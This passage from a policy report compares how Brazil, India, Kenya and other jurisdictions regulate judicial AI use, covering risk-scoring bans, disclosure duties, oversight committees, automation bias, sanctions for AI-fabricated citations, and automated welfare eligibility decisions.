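The results also depend on how cases are counted. Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) reports more than 15 million new cases in the first half of 2025, which suggests a full-year total closer to 30 million than to 40.7 million. That gap is much larger than the increase AI might explain.

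Lawyers are using AI. *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, an article on the legal directory Chambers, describes automated responses to automated consumer claims. It reports a trend but doesn't measure how many claims exist only because of AI.

The break-even calculation can include growth in filings. Suppose a case takes a judge 60 minutes and AI saves 12 of them. The judge can then decide 25% more cases in the same time. If filings grew 7% a year, they would use up that gain in just over three years. In a court that had been keeping pace with new cases, the queue would shrink during those years, but it would start to grow again if filings kept rising.

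More filings are not always a problem, since some will come from people who could not afford a lawyer before. Others will come from firms that file thousands of near-identical claims, and Atalaia, the CNJ's platform for spotting abusive lawsuits, has to tell the two apart. A false alarm could take up only a few minutes of a judge's time but delay a pensioner's valid claim by months, so the CNJ should have judges review a random sample of flagged lawsuits and publish how many turn out to be legitimate.

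## Writing rules for judges, staff and lawyers

A court that has tested an AI tool still has to decide who may use it and for what. It also has to decide what to ban, who approves tools, whether judges may use outside chatbots, what users must disclose, and who oversees the rules. Brazil, India and Kenya have made quite different choices on these points, though all three promise that a human will decide every case.

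### Which texts have legal force

| Text | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil: CNJ Resolution 615 | Binds all courts except the Supreme Federal Court | In force since July 2025 |
| India: draft regulations for courts | None until chief justices bring them into force | Draft |
| Kenya: draft AI policy for the judiciary | None yet; would bind judges, staff and suppliers | Draft, with no reported adoption |
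| Kerala: High Court policy | Binds the state's district courts, with disciplinary action for breaches | In force since July 2025 |
| Colombia: Constitutional Court ruling T-323 | Precedent for Colombian judges | In force; national guidelines followed in December 2024 |
| UNESCO: guidelines for courts and tribunals | None; advice to courts worldwide | Published in 2025 |

Under the draft regulations published by the Supreme Court of India, the Chief Justice of India would bring the rules into force for the Supreme Court, and each High Court's chief justice would do so for that court and the courts below it. The draft sets no deadline, and different provisions could start on different dates. Because India has 25 High Courts, a ban could apply in one state years before it applied in another.

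Kenya's judiciary has circulated drafts of two sets of AI rules to advocates, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Judiciary moves to regulate AI in courts over AI generated filings*. A policy would govern the judiciary and its suppliers, while practice directions, which are binding instructions on court procedure, would govern how people use AI in proceedings.

Colombia's rules grew out of a lawsuit. In January 2023 a judge in Cartagena, hearing an appeal about the cost of treating an autistic child, asked ChatGPT four questions and included the answers in the ruling. In ruling T-323, issued in August 2024, the Constitutional Court accepted that the judge had reached the decision before consulting ChatGPT, so it had not replaced human reasoning. The court set out principles for other judges, including transparency, privacy and checking the output, and ordered the council that administers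 the judiciary to issue guidelines.

UNESCO's guidelines can work only through texts like Kenya's draft, which matches them on transparency and on not delegating decisions to machines, according to *Judiciary Moves to Regulate AI Use in Courtrooms After Fake AI Citations* (Ngugi, 2026).

Some judiciaries have moved quickly by issuing a short practice direction. Trinidad and Tobago's Chief Justice issued one on generative AI on 7 July 2026, and it took effect the next day (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *CJ lays out AI rules for Judiciary*, 2026). *Morocco's Judiciary Issues AI Rules* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the country's Supreme Council of the Judiciary has issued guidelines that allow AI to help judges with research and preparation but never to replace them. South Africa's judges resolved at a conference in July 2026 to finalise their draft policy, but had not done so by October. By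 then one judge had used ChatGPT to reconcile car payments (Mawson, *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready*, 2026).

### Banning a reoffending score

Software that scores how likely an accused person is to reoffend usually compares the person's age, record and charges with those of past defendants, and bases the score on the share of similar defendants who were arrested again.

Article 10 of the CNJ resolution bans tools that assess people's traits or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending "in the justification of judicial decisions". This wording would not cover a court that used the same score to decide which prisoners' files to review first, because the court would not be justifying a decision with it. The tool would probably count as high-risk, because the resolution's annex puts software that identifies behavioural patterns in that class, so the court would have to assess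 its impact but could still use it. It would also be hard to catch a judge who looked at a score and left it out of the written reasons.

India's draft regulations ban risk scoring "for any purpose in Court processes", including bail, flight risk and the credibility of witnesses. They also ban using AI to infer the future conduct of anyone in a case, so a judge could not avoid the first ban by asking a chatbot for a prediction in words instead of a score. A chief justice could relax most of the regulations for a particular system, but not these bans.

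The Indian draft is less clear about scores produced outside the courts. A police officer opposing bail might attach a score from the police force's own software. The regulations govern how courts use AI, and another clause implies that a party may submit AI output as evidence if the party discloses its source. The final text should state whether a judge must disregard such a score.

Kenya's draft does not ban scoring. Its risk matrix classes tools that aid legal interpretation, evidence review or "outcome prediction" as high-risk. The Judiciary of Kenya would allow them if a person verified every output, auditors checked for bias, and the Judicial Service Commission or the Chief Registrar, the judiciary's top administrator, formally authorised them. The matrix doesn't mention bail or reoffending, but Ngugi reads it as placing bail assessment in the strictest tier, which is the natural interpretation.

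A separate Kenyan rule forbids judges from asking third-party tools to predict the outcome of ongoing proceedings. Kenya could therefore approve a reoffending score that its own engineers built but reject an identical one that a supplier runs. The rule protects the confidentiality of case files, but the accused would face the same score either way.

The main argument for a ban is that the data record arrests, not crimes. People from a heavily policed neighbourhood will look more dangerous than people who commit the same offences elsewhere. Another argument is that a person's score is based on what similar people did.

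The ban is the safer choice until courts have large, consistent records of whom judges release and what those people do next. India's wording is better than Brazil's because it covers every use within the courts. Opponents of a ban can reply that judges already predict reoffending whenever they decide on bail, and that nobody can audit a judge's intuition. Using New York City records, the American computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that following an algorithm's ranking could have cut jailing by up to 42% with no rise in crime. A similar cut could matter a great deal in India, where about three quarters of prisoners are awaiting trial or its outcome. But the estimate came from a simulation that depended on such records, and a court without them could not tell whether a score was accurate for its own defendants.

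### Letting a chatbot read the case file

Commercial chatbots that summarise case files are harder to write rules for, because they are more useful and judges can start using them without anyone's help. For example, a judge might want to give one a 300-page civil file that contains nothing under seal.

In Brazil the judge may use an outside chatbot to summarize documents. The annex to Resolution 615 lists document summaries as low-risk if a person supervises them, and Article 19 allows outside chatbots under the conditions on training, reporting and data already described. But Article 19 forbids outside chatbots for any high-risk purpose, which includes weighing contested evidence. The judge could therefore break the rule by asking, in the same chat, which witness is more convincing. The court's internal log has to record that the judge used AI, but the resolution does not require it to record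 what the judge asked.

India's draft regulations list summaries among the permissible uses of AI, but a judge would still need written approval for the tool and separate written authorisation before sending the parties' personal details to an outside system. Using a private subscription without these would breach the regulations. However, the draft's list of prohibited uses does not include unapproved tools, and the duty to report violations and the special remedy for people harmed by AI cover only that list. The duty and the remedy would probably apply to a judge who used an unapproved chatbot only if the chat also exposed the court's confidential deliberations.

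Kenya's draft rules forbid judges to use chatbots on case files. Judges and staff may use third-party tools to write meeting agendas, draft internal memos or correct the grammar of public documents, but not to summarise pleadings or evidence, or to draft or edit judgments. Staff would also have to use invented data in training.

Kerala's policy is closer to Kenya's than to the national draft. It tells district judges and their staff to avoid cloud services such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek unless the High Court has approved them. It also forbids them to use AI to reach findings or decide what relief to grant.

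Brazil's rule carries some risk but reveals more about what judges do. Kenya's rule is simpler to explain and protects witnesses better if judges obey it. But a magistrate with a long list of files and a free chatbot on a phone has a strong reason to disobey and no reason to admit it. A ban works best when the court offers a substitute. In Kenya, extending the Mahakama AI pilot from legal research to summaries would probably improve compliance more than adding to the policy.

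### Who approves a tool, and who has to prove the case

Brazil lets each court adopt tools, but the CNJ's national AI committee can later limit or prohibit a commercial chatbot if the chatbot has broken the data and safety conditions or there is good reason to expect that it will. India and Kenya would both require a committee's approval first.

Prior approval stops bad tools before courts use them on cases, but it is slow. India's committees would have to meet only once every three months, and developers often release new versions of their models within that time. Under the draft, administrative tools that handle no personal data and resemble an approved tool would get a faster decision, within 30 days. Almost all court tools handle personal data, so this faster route would mostly help with tools for tasks like booking rooms.

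Under India's draft, committees are also to presume in favour of adoption "unless proved otherwise" (Regulation 16) and to prefer active adoption where other things are equal (Regulation 17, headed "Innovation over Restraint"). Kenya's draft takes what it calls a precautionary approach, under which the judiciary may not deploy a tool if the risk is intolerable or if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

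The strongest argument for India's presumption is that delay also does harm. More than 58 million cases are pending, and if a committee takes a year to approve a good transcription tool, witnesses keep waiting. Nobody blames the committee for that delay, but it can expect criticism if it approves a bad tool, so without some push officials will tend to refuse too often.

But the presumption puts the burden of proof on the people with the least information. A bar association that doubts a tool has no access to its error rates, while the supplier and the court's technical staff do. LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court's advocates-on-record, the lawyers entitled to file cases there, urged caution in July 2026. It would be fairer to apply the presumption only after the results of a pilot are public.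 Regulation 16 points in this direction by calling on courts to seek out tools that "demonstrably" help, but it does not state who must show that a tool helps.

The presumption could also open Kerala's stricter policy to challenge. Under the draft, a restriction on a tool could go no further than the concern behind it requires. Someone could argue that Kerala's rule against using AI to reach findings is too broad, because a judge could check the output. High Court committees could issue directions to suit local needs, but only ones consistent with national standards. If the Supreme Court means its regulations to be a minimum that High Courts may exceed, it should say so.

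### What judges must tell the parties

In Brazil, judges decide whether to mention in a judgment that generative AI helped draft it. Courts must still tell the public about AI in general terms, and the main screen of their electronic case systems must list the AI models in use and their versions. A lawyer can find out which models the court uses but may not learn whether the judge used one in a client's case.

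India's draft would require courts to inform the parties "in a timely and accessible manner" whenever an AI tool materially assists in a way that may affect their proceedings. The duty covers every permitted use, from legal research to scheduling. Courts would also declare their own use on a standard form.

Kenya's draft lists disclosure among its principles, but its rules for judges contain no duty to notify the parties. The impact assessment form includes only a question for the project team about whether it gives litigants notice.

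Brazil's choice to log judges' AI use internally, rather than require them to declare it, is more defensible than critics usually allow. Judges use software for tasks as trivial as correcting commas, so if they had to declare every use, every judgment would soon end with a standard sentence that nobody would read. Losing parties might also appeal because of that sentence, and judges who expected such appeals would have a reason to hide their use. The internal log records the use without creating these incentives.

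A party cannot challenge a judge's use of AI without knowing about it. Colombia's Constitutional Court could examine the use of ChatGPT in Cartagena because the judge had included the exchange in the ruling. Motta reported that in Brazil only about one in twenty judges who use AI disclose it systematically. The bar has a right to see impact assessments when a tool seems to violate rights, but that is little help to a lawyer who doesn't know the judge used the tool.

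The Colombian ruling also shows why a log matters. Its reasoning depends on the judge having decided before consulting the chatbot. A judge's own account is weak evidence of that order, since almost any judge would say the same. A log with the time of each use could show whether the judge decided first, but Brazil's resolution reserves its log for statistics, monitoring and audit and gives the parties no right to see it.

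A rule could require courts to log every use of AI, as in Brazil, and to tell the parties when AI had summarised their evidence or proposed text for the court's reasons, as India's test of material assistance implies. An appeal court could then open the log if a party showed a specific error. India's draft provides a remedy only for prohibited uses, so a party whom the court failed to notify would have to rely on the ordinary law.

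### What lawyers and litigants must declare

Courts have been more willing to demand that lawyers disclose their use of AI than that judges do. Jamaica's disclosure form is among the simplest. Under the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings*, the person filing a document names the tool and its version, identifies the parts it helped prepare, and confirms that they have independently checked all the information and citations.

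Kenya's draft practice directions would require advocates to disclose their use of AI in pleadings, submissions, affidavits and witness statements, and to verify every authority they cite, according to Nairobi Law Monthly. Advocates could not file a document that AI had wholly generated "without meaningful human review, revision and professional judgment". The duty to verify is easier to enforce than this ban, because a clerk can look up a citation in minutes but can't reliably tell from a finished document how much thought a lawyer gave it.

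Brazil's resolution covers the judiciary's own use of AI, while other rules govern lawyers' filings. India's draft would require lawyers and parties to attach a declaration to any AI-assisted document.

India's draft also imposes a much heavier duty, oddly placed in its definition of generative AI. Nobody may file AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified through "a designated centralised mechanism". A new AI Content Verification Authority would set the standards. If lawyers used a chatbot for one document in 1% of India's pending cases, the mechanism would have 580,000 documents to verify. The clause makes sense for photographs and recordings, where a convincing fake could decide a case, but for written argument the lawyer's declaration and the judge's reading should be enough.

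The case of Nayan Savla shows what can happen when a court has no rule on AI. Savla, who represented himself, won a case against Kenya's Commission on Administrative Justice over its handling of his complaints. In April 2026 the judge set aside his own judgment because AI had generated Savla's pleadings, according to *When the Drafter is Algorithmic*, a commentary from CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The judge held that unknown drafting tools gave their user an unfair advantage over an opponent who followed the ordinary rules. He also objected that the court could not know which commands Savla had given the computer.

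The Commission had not pointed to any invented case or false quotation. CIPIT argues that Kenya's procedural rules govern what a pleading contains and who takes responsibility for it, but do not require anyone to explain how they wrote it. This seems right, since nobody asks an advocate which textbook or junior colleague helped with a draft. The judge was worried about fairness, but for many litigants fairness is a reason to allow AI, because someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other help.

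Under the draft practice directions, a litigant without a lawyer would attach a disclosure statement in a set form. Savla could probably have filed the same documents with that statement and kept his judgment. The form should be short and in plain language, because someone who misunderstands it could lose a good case over a missing signature.

### Who sits on the oversight body

Article 15 of Resolution 615 gives Brazil's national AI committee 14 full members. In the version that the National Council of Justice (CNJ) issued in 2025, CNJ councillors, judges, court staff and representatives of judicial schools can vote. The bar, public prosecutors, public defenders and civil society hold about four of the 14 full seats and can speak but not vote. The CNJ amended the article in March 2026.

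There is a fair reason to withhold the vote from some of them. Prosecutors are a party to almost every criminal case, and a vote on which software judges may use would give them influence that the defence lacked. Members of the bar also appear before the courts every day. The argument is weaker for civil society representatives, most of whom have no cases of their own. Withholding the vote also lets judges decide without the agreement of the other people affected by the tools.

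The committee's decisions can go to the full council of the CNJ, where outsiders have some votes. The council's 15 members include two lawyers, two prosecutors and two citizens whom Congress chooses. A member of the bar who lost an argument in the committee could try to take it to the council.

India's Apex Body would have at least 12 members, six of them judges. The others would be experts on finance and cyber security, a representative of a leading institution, a professor from the National Judicial Academy, at least one advocate and a senior official from the ministry responsible for information technology. The draft does not distinguish between voting and non-voting members, so the advocate would have a stronger position than the Brazilian bar does. But the Chief Justice of India would choose almost all the members. The government, the courts' most frequent litigant, would also have a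 seat, while legal aid lawyers, who defend many of the people it prosecutes, would not.

The High Court committees would matter more to most litigants because they would approve the tools used in trial courts. Each committee would have at least three judges and staff from its own secretariat, but no lawyers or members of the public.

Kenya's draft would give the job of approving tools to the committee that runs the judiciary's electronic case management system. This saves money and uses people who understand the technology. But the committee would be judging tools designed to plug into its own system, and it might find it hard to refuse one that the system already depended on. The draft reserves no seats for outsiders. The Law Society of Kenya and committees of court users would help write the practice directions, but they would have no regular part in approving tools.

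A judiciary that will not give every committee member a vote could still give non-voting members more influence by requiring the committee to publish any written objection from them, together with its answer. If the tool went wrong in the way they had predicted, defenders and civil society groups could then show the published objection to a journalist or a court.

### Whether a human really decides

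Kenya's draft leaves "ultimate authority" with judicial officers. India's puts AI strictly below human judgment, and Brazil's resolution forbids any system from replacing the user's final authority. These provisions establish who signs the judgment, but they don't ensure that the person signing has thought independently. There are two reasons to doubt that they will have.

The first is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own observations. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events when the aid failed to alert them, and they followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were students, not judges,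 but a good court tool would create the same conditions that made them careless, because it would usually be right and checks would seldom find errors.

Workload makes this worse. Reading the 300-page file at a minute a page takes five hours, and Brazilian judges average less than an hour per decision. A judge who verifies a summary by reading the whole file saves no time, but one who only checks that the summary sounds sensible will miss omissions, which leave no trace in it. Staff who read files for judges also leave things out, but a judge can learn over the years which clerk is careless about dates. A chatbot's weaknesses are harder to learn because the supplier may change the underlying model without the judge noticing.

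Several provisions address the problem. Brazil bans tools that make users wholly dependent on a proposed result, and requires systems to let users see the data and methods behind the output. For high-risk tools, its courts must record how much human supervision contributed to the results. All three judiciaries would train judges on AI's weaknesses. Kerala requires courts to record each use of AI, including how a person verified the output. Kenya's checklist for outside tools includes evidence of fact-checking, such as cross-references, which is more useful than a signature because a supervisor can check it.

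Article 2 of the Brazilian resolution calls for human participation at every stage, but exempts auxiliary tools that increase efficiency, automate procedural services and support decisions. Nearly every court tool does at least one of these things, so the exemption undercuts the principle. It probably changes little in practice, because Article 19 still requires the judge to review what a chatbot produces, but it is strange to include it among the founding principles.

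Kenya's draft classes automation bias as an "intolerable" risk and prohibits tools whose risks are intolerable. Any tool that advises a judge can cause automation bias, so the draft, read literally, bans the decision-support tools that its own matrix allows. Its impact assessment form also lists "Human-out-of-the-loop" as one of three models of human oversight to choose from.

India's draft contains the most serious exception. Regulation 8 treats AI output as advisory and requires reasonable care to verify it before use. But the officer responsible for a tool may skip verification "for reasons to be recorded in writing". The draft does not list acceptable reasons, so an officer could cite a heavy workload. It also does not require the officer to send the reasons to anyone or tell the parties.

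Another part of the draft limits the damage by barring AI systems from adjudication or sentencing without a "Human-in-the-Loop", which the draft defines to include mandatory verification. Nobody may relax that rule, so an officer could not skip the check on a proposed sentence. But under the draft's definitions, summarising a file or finding precedents is not adjudication. The officer could therefore pass on an unchecked summary, and the judge could decide the case with complete independence but from incorrect facts.

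The drafters may have had emergencies or very routine tasks in mind. They could limit the exception to those and exclude anything a judge will rely on in deciding a case. They could also require officers to report each use of the exception to the AI Secretariat, which would soon see whether a registry was skipping checks every week.

Courts could also measure how well their human checks work. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see how many their staff catch. A judicial academy could run a similar test in training by giving judges AI summaries of closed files with a few planted errors and the same time limits they face at work. If most judges missed an omitted witness, the court would know that its rule on human review was not reliably catching errors, and it could allow the tool for fewer tasks.

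## Handling fabricated citations and other misuse in court

Rules on AI matter only if courts notice breaches and respond to them. Courts have caught fabricated citations more often than any other breach. An Indian property case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, shows how a fabricated citation can enter a judgment and what happens afterwards.

### From a trial court to the Supreme Court

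A trial court in Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, sent a lawyer to record the physical features of a disputed property. The defendants objected to the lawyer's report. On 19 August 2025 the judge rejected their objections, citing four precedents that did not exist, each with a name, year, volume and page.

The defendants noticed the fake citations and went to the High Court, which asked the judge for an explanation. The judge admitted that an AI tool had produced the citations, pleaded good faith and promised to be more careful, according to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won't Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*. In January 2026 the High Court let the order stand because the judge had stated and applied the law correctly. It added that the report was only one piece of evidence, which the defendants could still contest at trial.

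The defendants then went to the Supreme Court of India. In its order of 27 February 2026, *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. Versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026), the court declared that basing a decision on fake judgments "would be a misconduct and legal consequence shall follow". It did not punish the trial judge or set aside the trial judge's order. Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe told the trial court not to act on the property report for the time being. They also asked the government's senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India to respond, and appointed a senior advocate to help the court decide what the consequences should be. The order is interim, and the case was apparently still pending in December 2026.

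### When one false precedent cancels a judgment

The same two judges went further on 2 July 2026, in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh Versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr* (2026). A company tribunal in Mumbai had opened insolvency proceedings against a firm that had guaranteed a loan, citing six precedents. The Supreme Court found that three did not exist, one citation led to a different case, and the other two were real judgments that did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal quoted. The bank stated on affidavit that its lawyers had cited none of the six and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. The appellate tribunal had repeated all six without noticing the errors.

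The court held that a decision relying on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. It set aside both tribunals' orders and sent the case back for a fresh decision. This contradicts the reasoning of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, which had asked only whether the law was right.

There is a good argument for the strict rule. A judge who quotes invented paragraphs has evidently not read the cases, so an appeal court has little reason to trust the rest of the research. But the rule also harms the parties. The bank lost an order it had won 22 months earlier, through no fault of its own. The judgment also requires courts to set aside a decision if even "an iota" of fake material enters it, so a ruling with nine real precedents and one fake would have to be set aside. Appeal courts could instead annul a decision only when a fake supports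 a disputed point, and substitute a genuine authority when nobody disputes the law.

The court was harder on lawyers than on judges. It said that citing unverified AI-generated precedents is misconduct for a lawyer but "a serious lapse" for a judge. It told the Bar Council to form a committee and set out disciplinary action for lawyers, but gave no similar instruction for judges.

Courts continued to receive fake precedents. In October 2026 the Supreme Court criticised an advocate who had blamed the clients for apparently AI-generated judgments in a compilation filed for them, as Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments*.

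### Kenya, South Africa and Brazil

Supreme Court judge Isaac Lenaola said in a speech reported by CIO Africa that Kenyan courts had seen seven incidents involving false authorities by the time the judiciary was finishing its draft AI policy, and that none of the authorities had influenced a judgment. A year earlier, Lenaola had described submissions in beautiful language whose authorities all proved fake when the judge looked them up, according to Capital FM (2025).

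*Judges raise concern over lawyers use of AI in cases* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that in July 2025 Justice Kizito Magare found fictitious citations in a lawyer's submissions. The dispute was over an alleged debt of 97,200 shillings, about 750 dollars. Magare dismissed the case, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *High Court ruling sparks debate on AI use in Kenyan legal filings*.

The harshest of these Kenyan responses fell on Nayan Savla, who represented himself and had not been shown to have fabricated anything. He lost a judgment in April 2026 because AI had drafted his pleadings. The judge also ordered him to pay costs and barred him from filing machine-generated pleadings in any court until a law allows them, according to Radio Generation's *Court rules undisclosed AI drafting of pleadings violates fair trial*. A month earlier, another judge had struck out an application in a second case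 of his for breaking procedural rules and ordered a fresh filing, as Capital FM's *Milimani court strikes out AI-generated application, orders fresh filing* (2026) reports.

South African judges refer lawyers who file fabricated citations to the profession's regulator, the Legal Practice Council. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, includes two such cases from 2025. In *Mavundla*, the High Court in Pietermaritzburg considered false citations in an application for leave to appeal. In *Northbound Processing*, the High Court in Gauteng made clear that lawyers face referral even if they acted in good faith and apologised sincerely.

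In 2023, a Brazilian federal judge signed a ruling that cited precedents ChatGPT had invented and attributed to the Superior Court of Justice. The losing side's lawyer could not find the precedents and complained. The judge blamed an excessive workload and a member of staff who had drafted part of the text. The CNJ opened an inquiry into the judge that November and within weeks set up the working group whose proposals led to Resolution 615.

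### Six responses compared

| Response | Example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Costs order | Bombay High Court, over fake citations | Whoever the court orders to pay |
| Striking out a document | Kenya, March 2026 | The litigant, even if a lawyer made the mistake |
| Referral to the bar | South Africa, 2025 | The lawyer |
| Inquiry into a judge | Brazil, 2023 | The judge |
| Annulled decision | India, July 2026 | Both parties, including an innocent winner |
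| Verification certificate | India's draft regulations | Everyone who files AI-assisted documents |

The Bombay costs orders appear in Tijoriwala's *AI-Generated Fake Judgments Under Fire*.

Referring a lawyer to the bar is usually the best response to a fabricated citation because the consequences fall on the person who could most easily have prevented the error. But the regulator may take years to act or do nothing. A costs order works faster, provided the court makes the lawyer pay personally instead of the client.

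Certifying that the authorities cited in a filing exist takes little effort, and it turns carelessness into a false statement to the court, which is easier to punish. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one American state's court rules now require filings to verify this. It also cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they search real legal databases. Newer versions probably hallucinate less, but lawyers who pay for these tools still need to check their citations.

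### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about material invented by AI. The list had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

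The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which is plausible, but recent quarters also look low partly because it takes time to find decisions. The four quarters of 2026, including an unfinished one with 117 cases, add up to 1,390, while the list grew by 1,622, so more than 200 of the additions must be older decisions that Charlotin found late.

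Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The list therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored without comment. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found that 1,492 of the 2,184 entries in October were American, and American court records are unusually easy to search. The list cannot show whether Kenyan lawyers are more careful than American ones.

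### Deterrence and people without lawyers

A fake citation wastes as much of an opponent's time when a self-represented litigant files it as when a lawyer does, which is a fair argument for treating both alike. The Kenyan judge in Savla's case took this view, holding that representing himself gave Savla no "leverage", according to The Standard's *Court's rejection of AI filings divides lawyers*.

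A sanction deters only people who know about it. Lawyers file documents every week and can learn from a colleague's fine, but a tenant who goes to court once in a lifetime will probably never have heard of the rule. A fine that a law firm can afford could also cost that tenant a month's income.

North American judges already treat lawyers and people who represent themselves differently. Among 50 consecutive entries that Charlotin lists from late April and early May 2026, nine of the 18 lawyers have a monetary penalty recorded, compared with none of the 28 people who represented themselves. Most of the self-represented received a warning, and one got permission to file again.

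Courts in Kenya and India could adopt the same approach openly. For a first offence by someone without a lawyer, the court could strike out the false citation, explain the problem and allow a corrected filing. It could order modest costs if the person did it again or lied about it. India's draft regulations make no exception for people without lawyers. Under Regulation 43, anyone who files fabricated AI material is fully responsible for it and cannot blame the tool, though the court can still choose what order to make.

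Sanctions also fall unevenly on lawyers. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 American cases found that they overwhelmingly involved solo lawyers and small firms. These lawyers often serve poorer clients and may not be able to afford a good research database. Free, searchable law reports would help them more than larger fines, because they could check citations without paying for a database.

Honesty should also reduce the penalty. Vaquill quotes an American appeal court that fined a lawyer 2,500 dollars and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been "more forthcoming". If admitting the mistake doesn't reduce the penalty, a lawyer who discovers a fabricated citation after filing has good reason to stay silent.

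Severe responses to misuse can also discourage careful use of AI. CIO Africa reports that 72.6% of Kenyan judges surveyed in February 2026 said they were afraid to use AI because of hallucinations. Some of that fear is healthy, but it may also keep judges from using tools that would save them time on low-risk work.

### The errors that courts miss

An invented case is easy to catch because anyone can look it up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of citation error. A database lookup finds cases that do not exist and citations that lead to a different case. Finding the other three (wrong page references, altered quotations and misrepresented rulings) requires the text of the judgment.

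In the Mumbai insolvency case, a lookup would have exposed four of the six precedents as fake. The other two were real cases with invented paragraphs, so they would have passed. Such errors may be replacing wholly invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that an American appeal court observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law.

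A biased summary is even harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot summarises a rent dispute for a judge and leaves out a receipt showing that the tenant paid in March. The judgment reads well and contains no false citations. The tenant may suspect that the judge overlooked the receipt, but judges also overlooked evidence before AI, so the tenant has no particular reason to suspect a chatbot. To find the cause, someone would have to obtain the summary and compare it with the whole file.

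To catch mistranslated testimony, someone who knows both languages has to listen to the recording. The witness seldom reads the transcript, and may not be able to read the language it is in. If the software translates "uncle" as "father", the sentence still makes sense, so the judge has no reason to doubt it.

The number of sanctions is therefore a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. If a judiciary has 100 filings that contain invented cases and 1,000 summaries with serious omissions, and it catches half of the filings but only 1% of the summaries, it will record 50 filings with fake citations and 10 bad summaries, although the bad summaries are ten times as common. A rise in sanctions could mean more misuse or better checking, and a fall could mean that errors have become harder to detect.

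Random checks would be more informative. A registry could look up every citation in 500 randomly chosen filings. If it found no fakes, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.6% of all filings contained one. Similarly, an interpreter could compare a random sample of recorded testimony with the transcripts, and a clerk could reread a random sample of files to check their summaries.

### India's proposed incident database

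The Supreme Court of India's draft court regulations would require each AI Secretariat to keep an AI Incident Database. Under Regulation 39, each entry would record the type of incident, its cause, how it happened, its consequences and the remedy. A High Court's secretariat would have to share its findings with the other High Courts and the national Apex Body, so that a fault found in one court could be fixed in others.

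The definition of an incident covers any event in which an AI system's use, error or failure harms someone, infringes a right, disrupts a court process, breaches confidentiality or creates a substantial risk of harm. A false precedent that a clerk catches before judgment could therefore count. So could a bad summary or transcript, which a list of sanctions would almost never include.

The duty to report is much narrower. The officer who supervises a "Court AI Tool" must report errors "with potential legal consequences", and private suppliers must report incidents involving their systems. But a chatbot on a judge's own phone has no supervising officer and no supplier under contract. The trial judge's error in Andhra Pradesh would fit the definition of an incident, yet if the judge used a private chatbot, it is unclear whether anyone would have had to report it. The final text should require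 any court that finds AI-fabricated material in a filing or judgment to send a short report to its secretariat.

The draft also does not protect people who report their own mistakes. Because the Supreme Court has called reliance on fake judgments misconduct, a judge who reports such an error could be supplying evidence for a disciplinary case. For decades, American pilots have usually been able to avoid a penalty by promptly reporting their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA. India could offer judges and clerks similar protection for honest, prompt reports, and keep discipline for those who conceal a mistake or repeat it.

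## Automating government decisions about citizens

A widow who loses her ration card because of a computer error often gets no hearing before the decision takes effect. She also usually has nobody to check it for her, whereas a litigant has a lawyer who can check whether a cited precedent exists. Welfare agencies and ministries make hundreds of thousands of decisions like this. Most of their software is older and simpler than a chatbot and consists of fixed rules, record-matching programs and statistical formulas.

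### From a database to a refusal

An agency usually starts by linking databases that other parts of the government built for their own purposes, such as vehicle, tax and death registers. Software joins the records that seem to belong to one person. This is easy if every database uses the same identity numbers, but otherwise the software has to compare names, addresses and birth dates. It then applies a rule, such as "no subsidised food for car owners", or calculates a score from many characteristics. Officials set a threshold, and people on the wrong side of it lose a benefit, pay more or get a visit from an inspector. The agency should then send them a notice explaining why, and they can appeal.

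Even an accurate test will mostly flag eligible people if few people are ineligible. Suppose that 2% of 1,000,000 households are ineligible for a benefit, and that a test correctly classifies 95% of eligible households and 95% of ineligible ones. It flags 19,000 of the 20,000 ineligible households, but also 49,000 of the 980,000 eligible ones. So 72% of the 68,000 flagged households are entitled to the benefit.

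The share of flagged households that a test gets wrong depends heavily on how many recipients are ineligible, which agencies can measure. Brazil's federal audit court, TCU, used home visits to check a benefit for poor elderly and disabled people, and estimated that 6.3% of recipients in May 2024 showed signs of exceeding the income limit. At that rate, the same test would still be wrong about 44% of the households it flagged.

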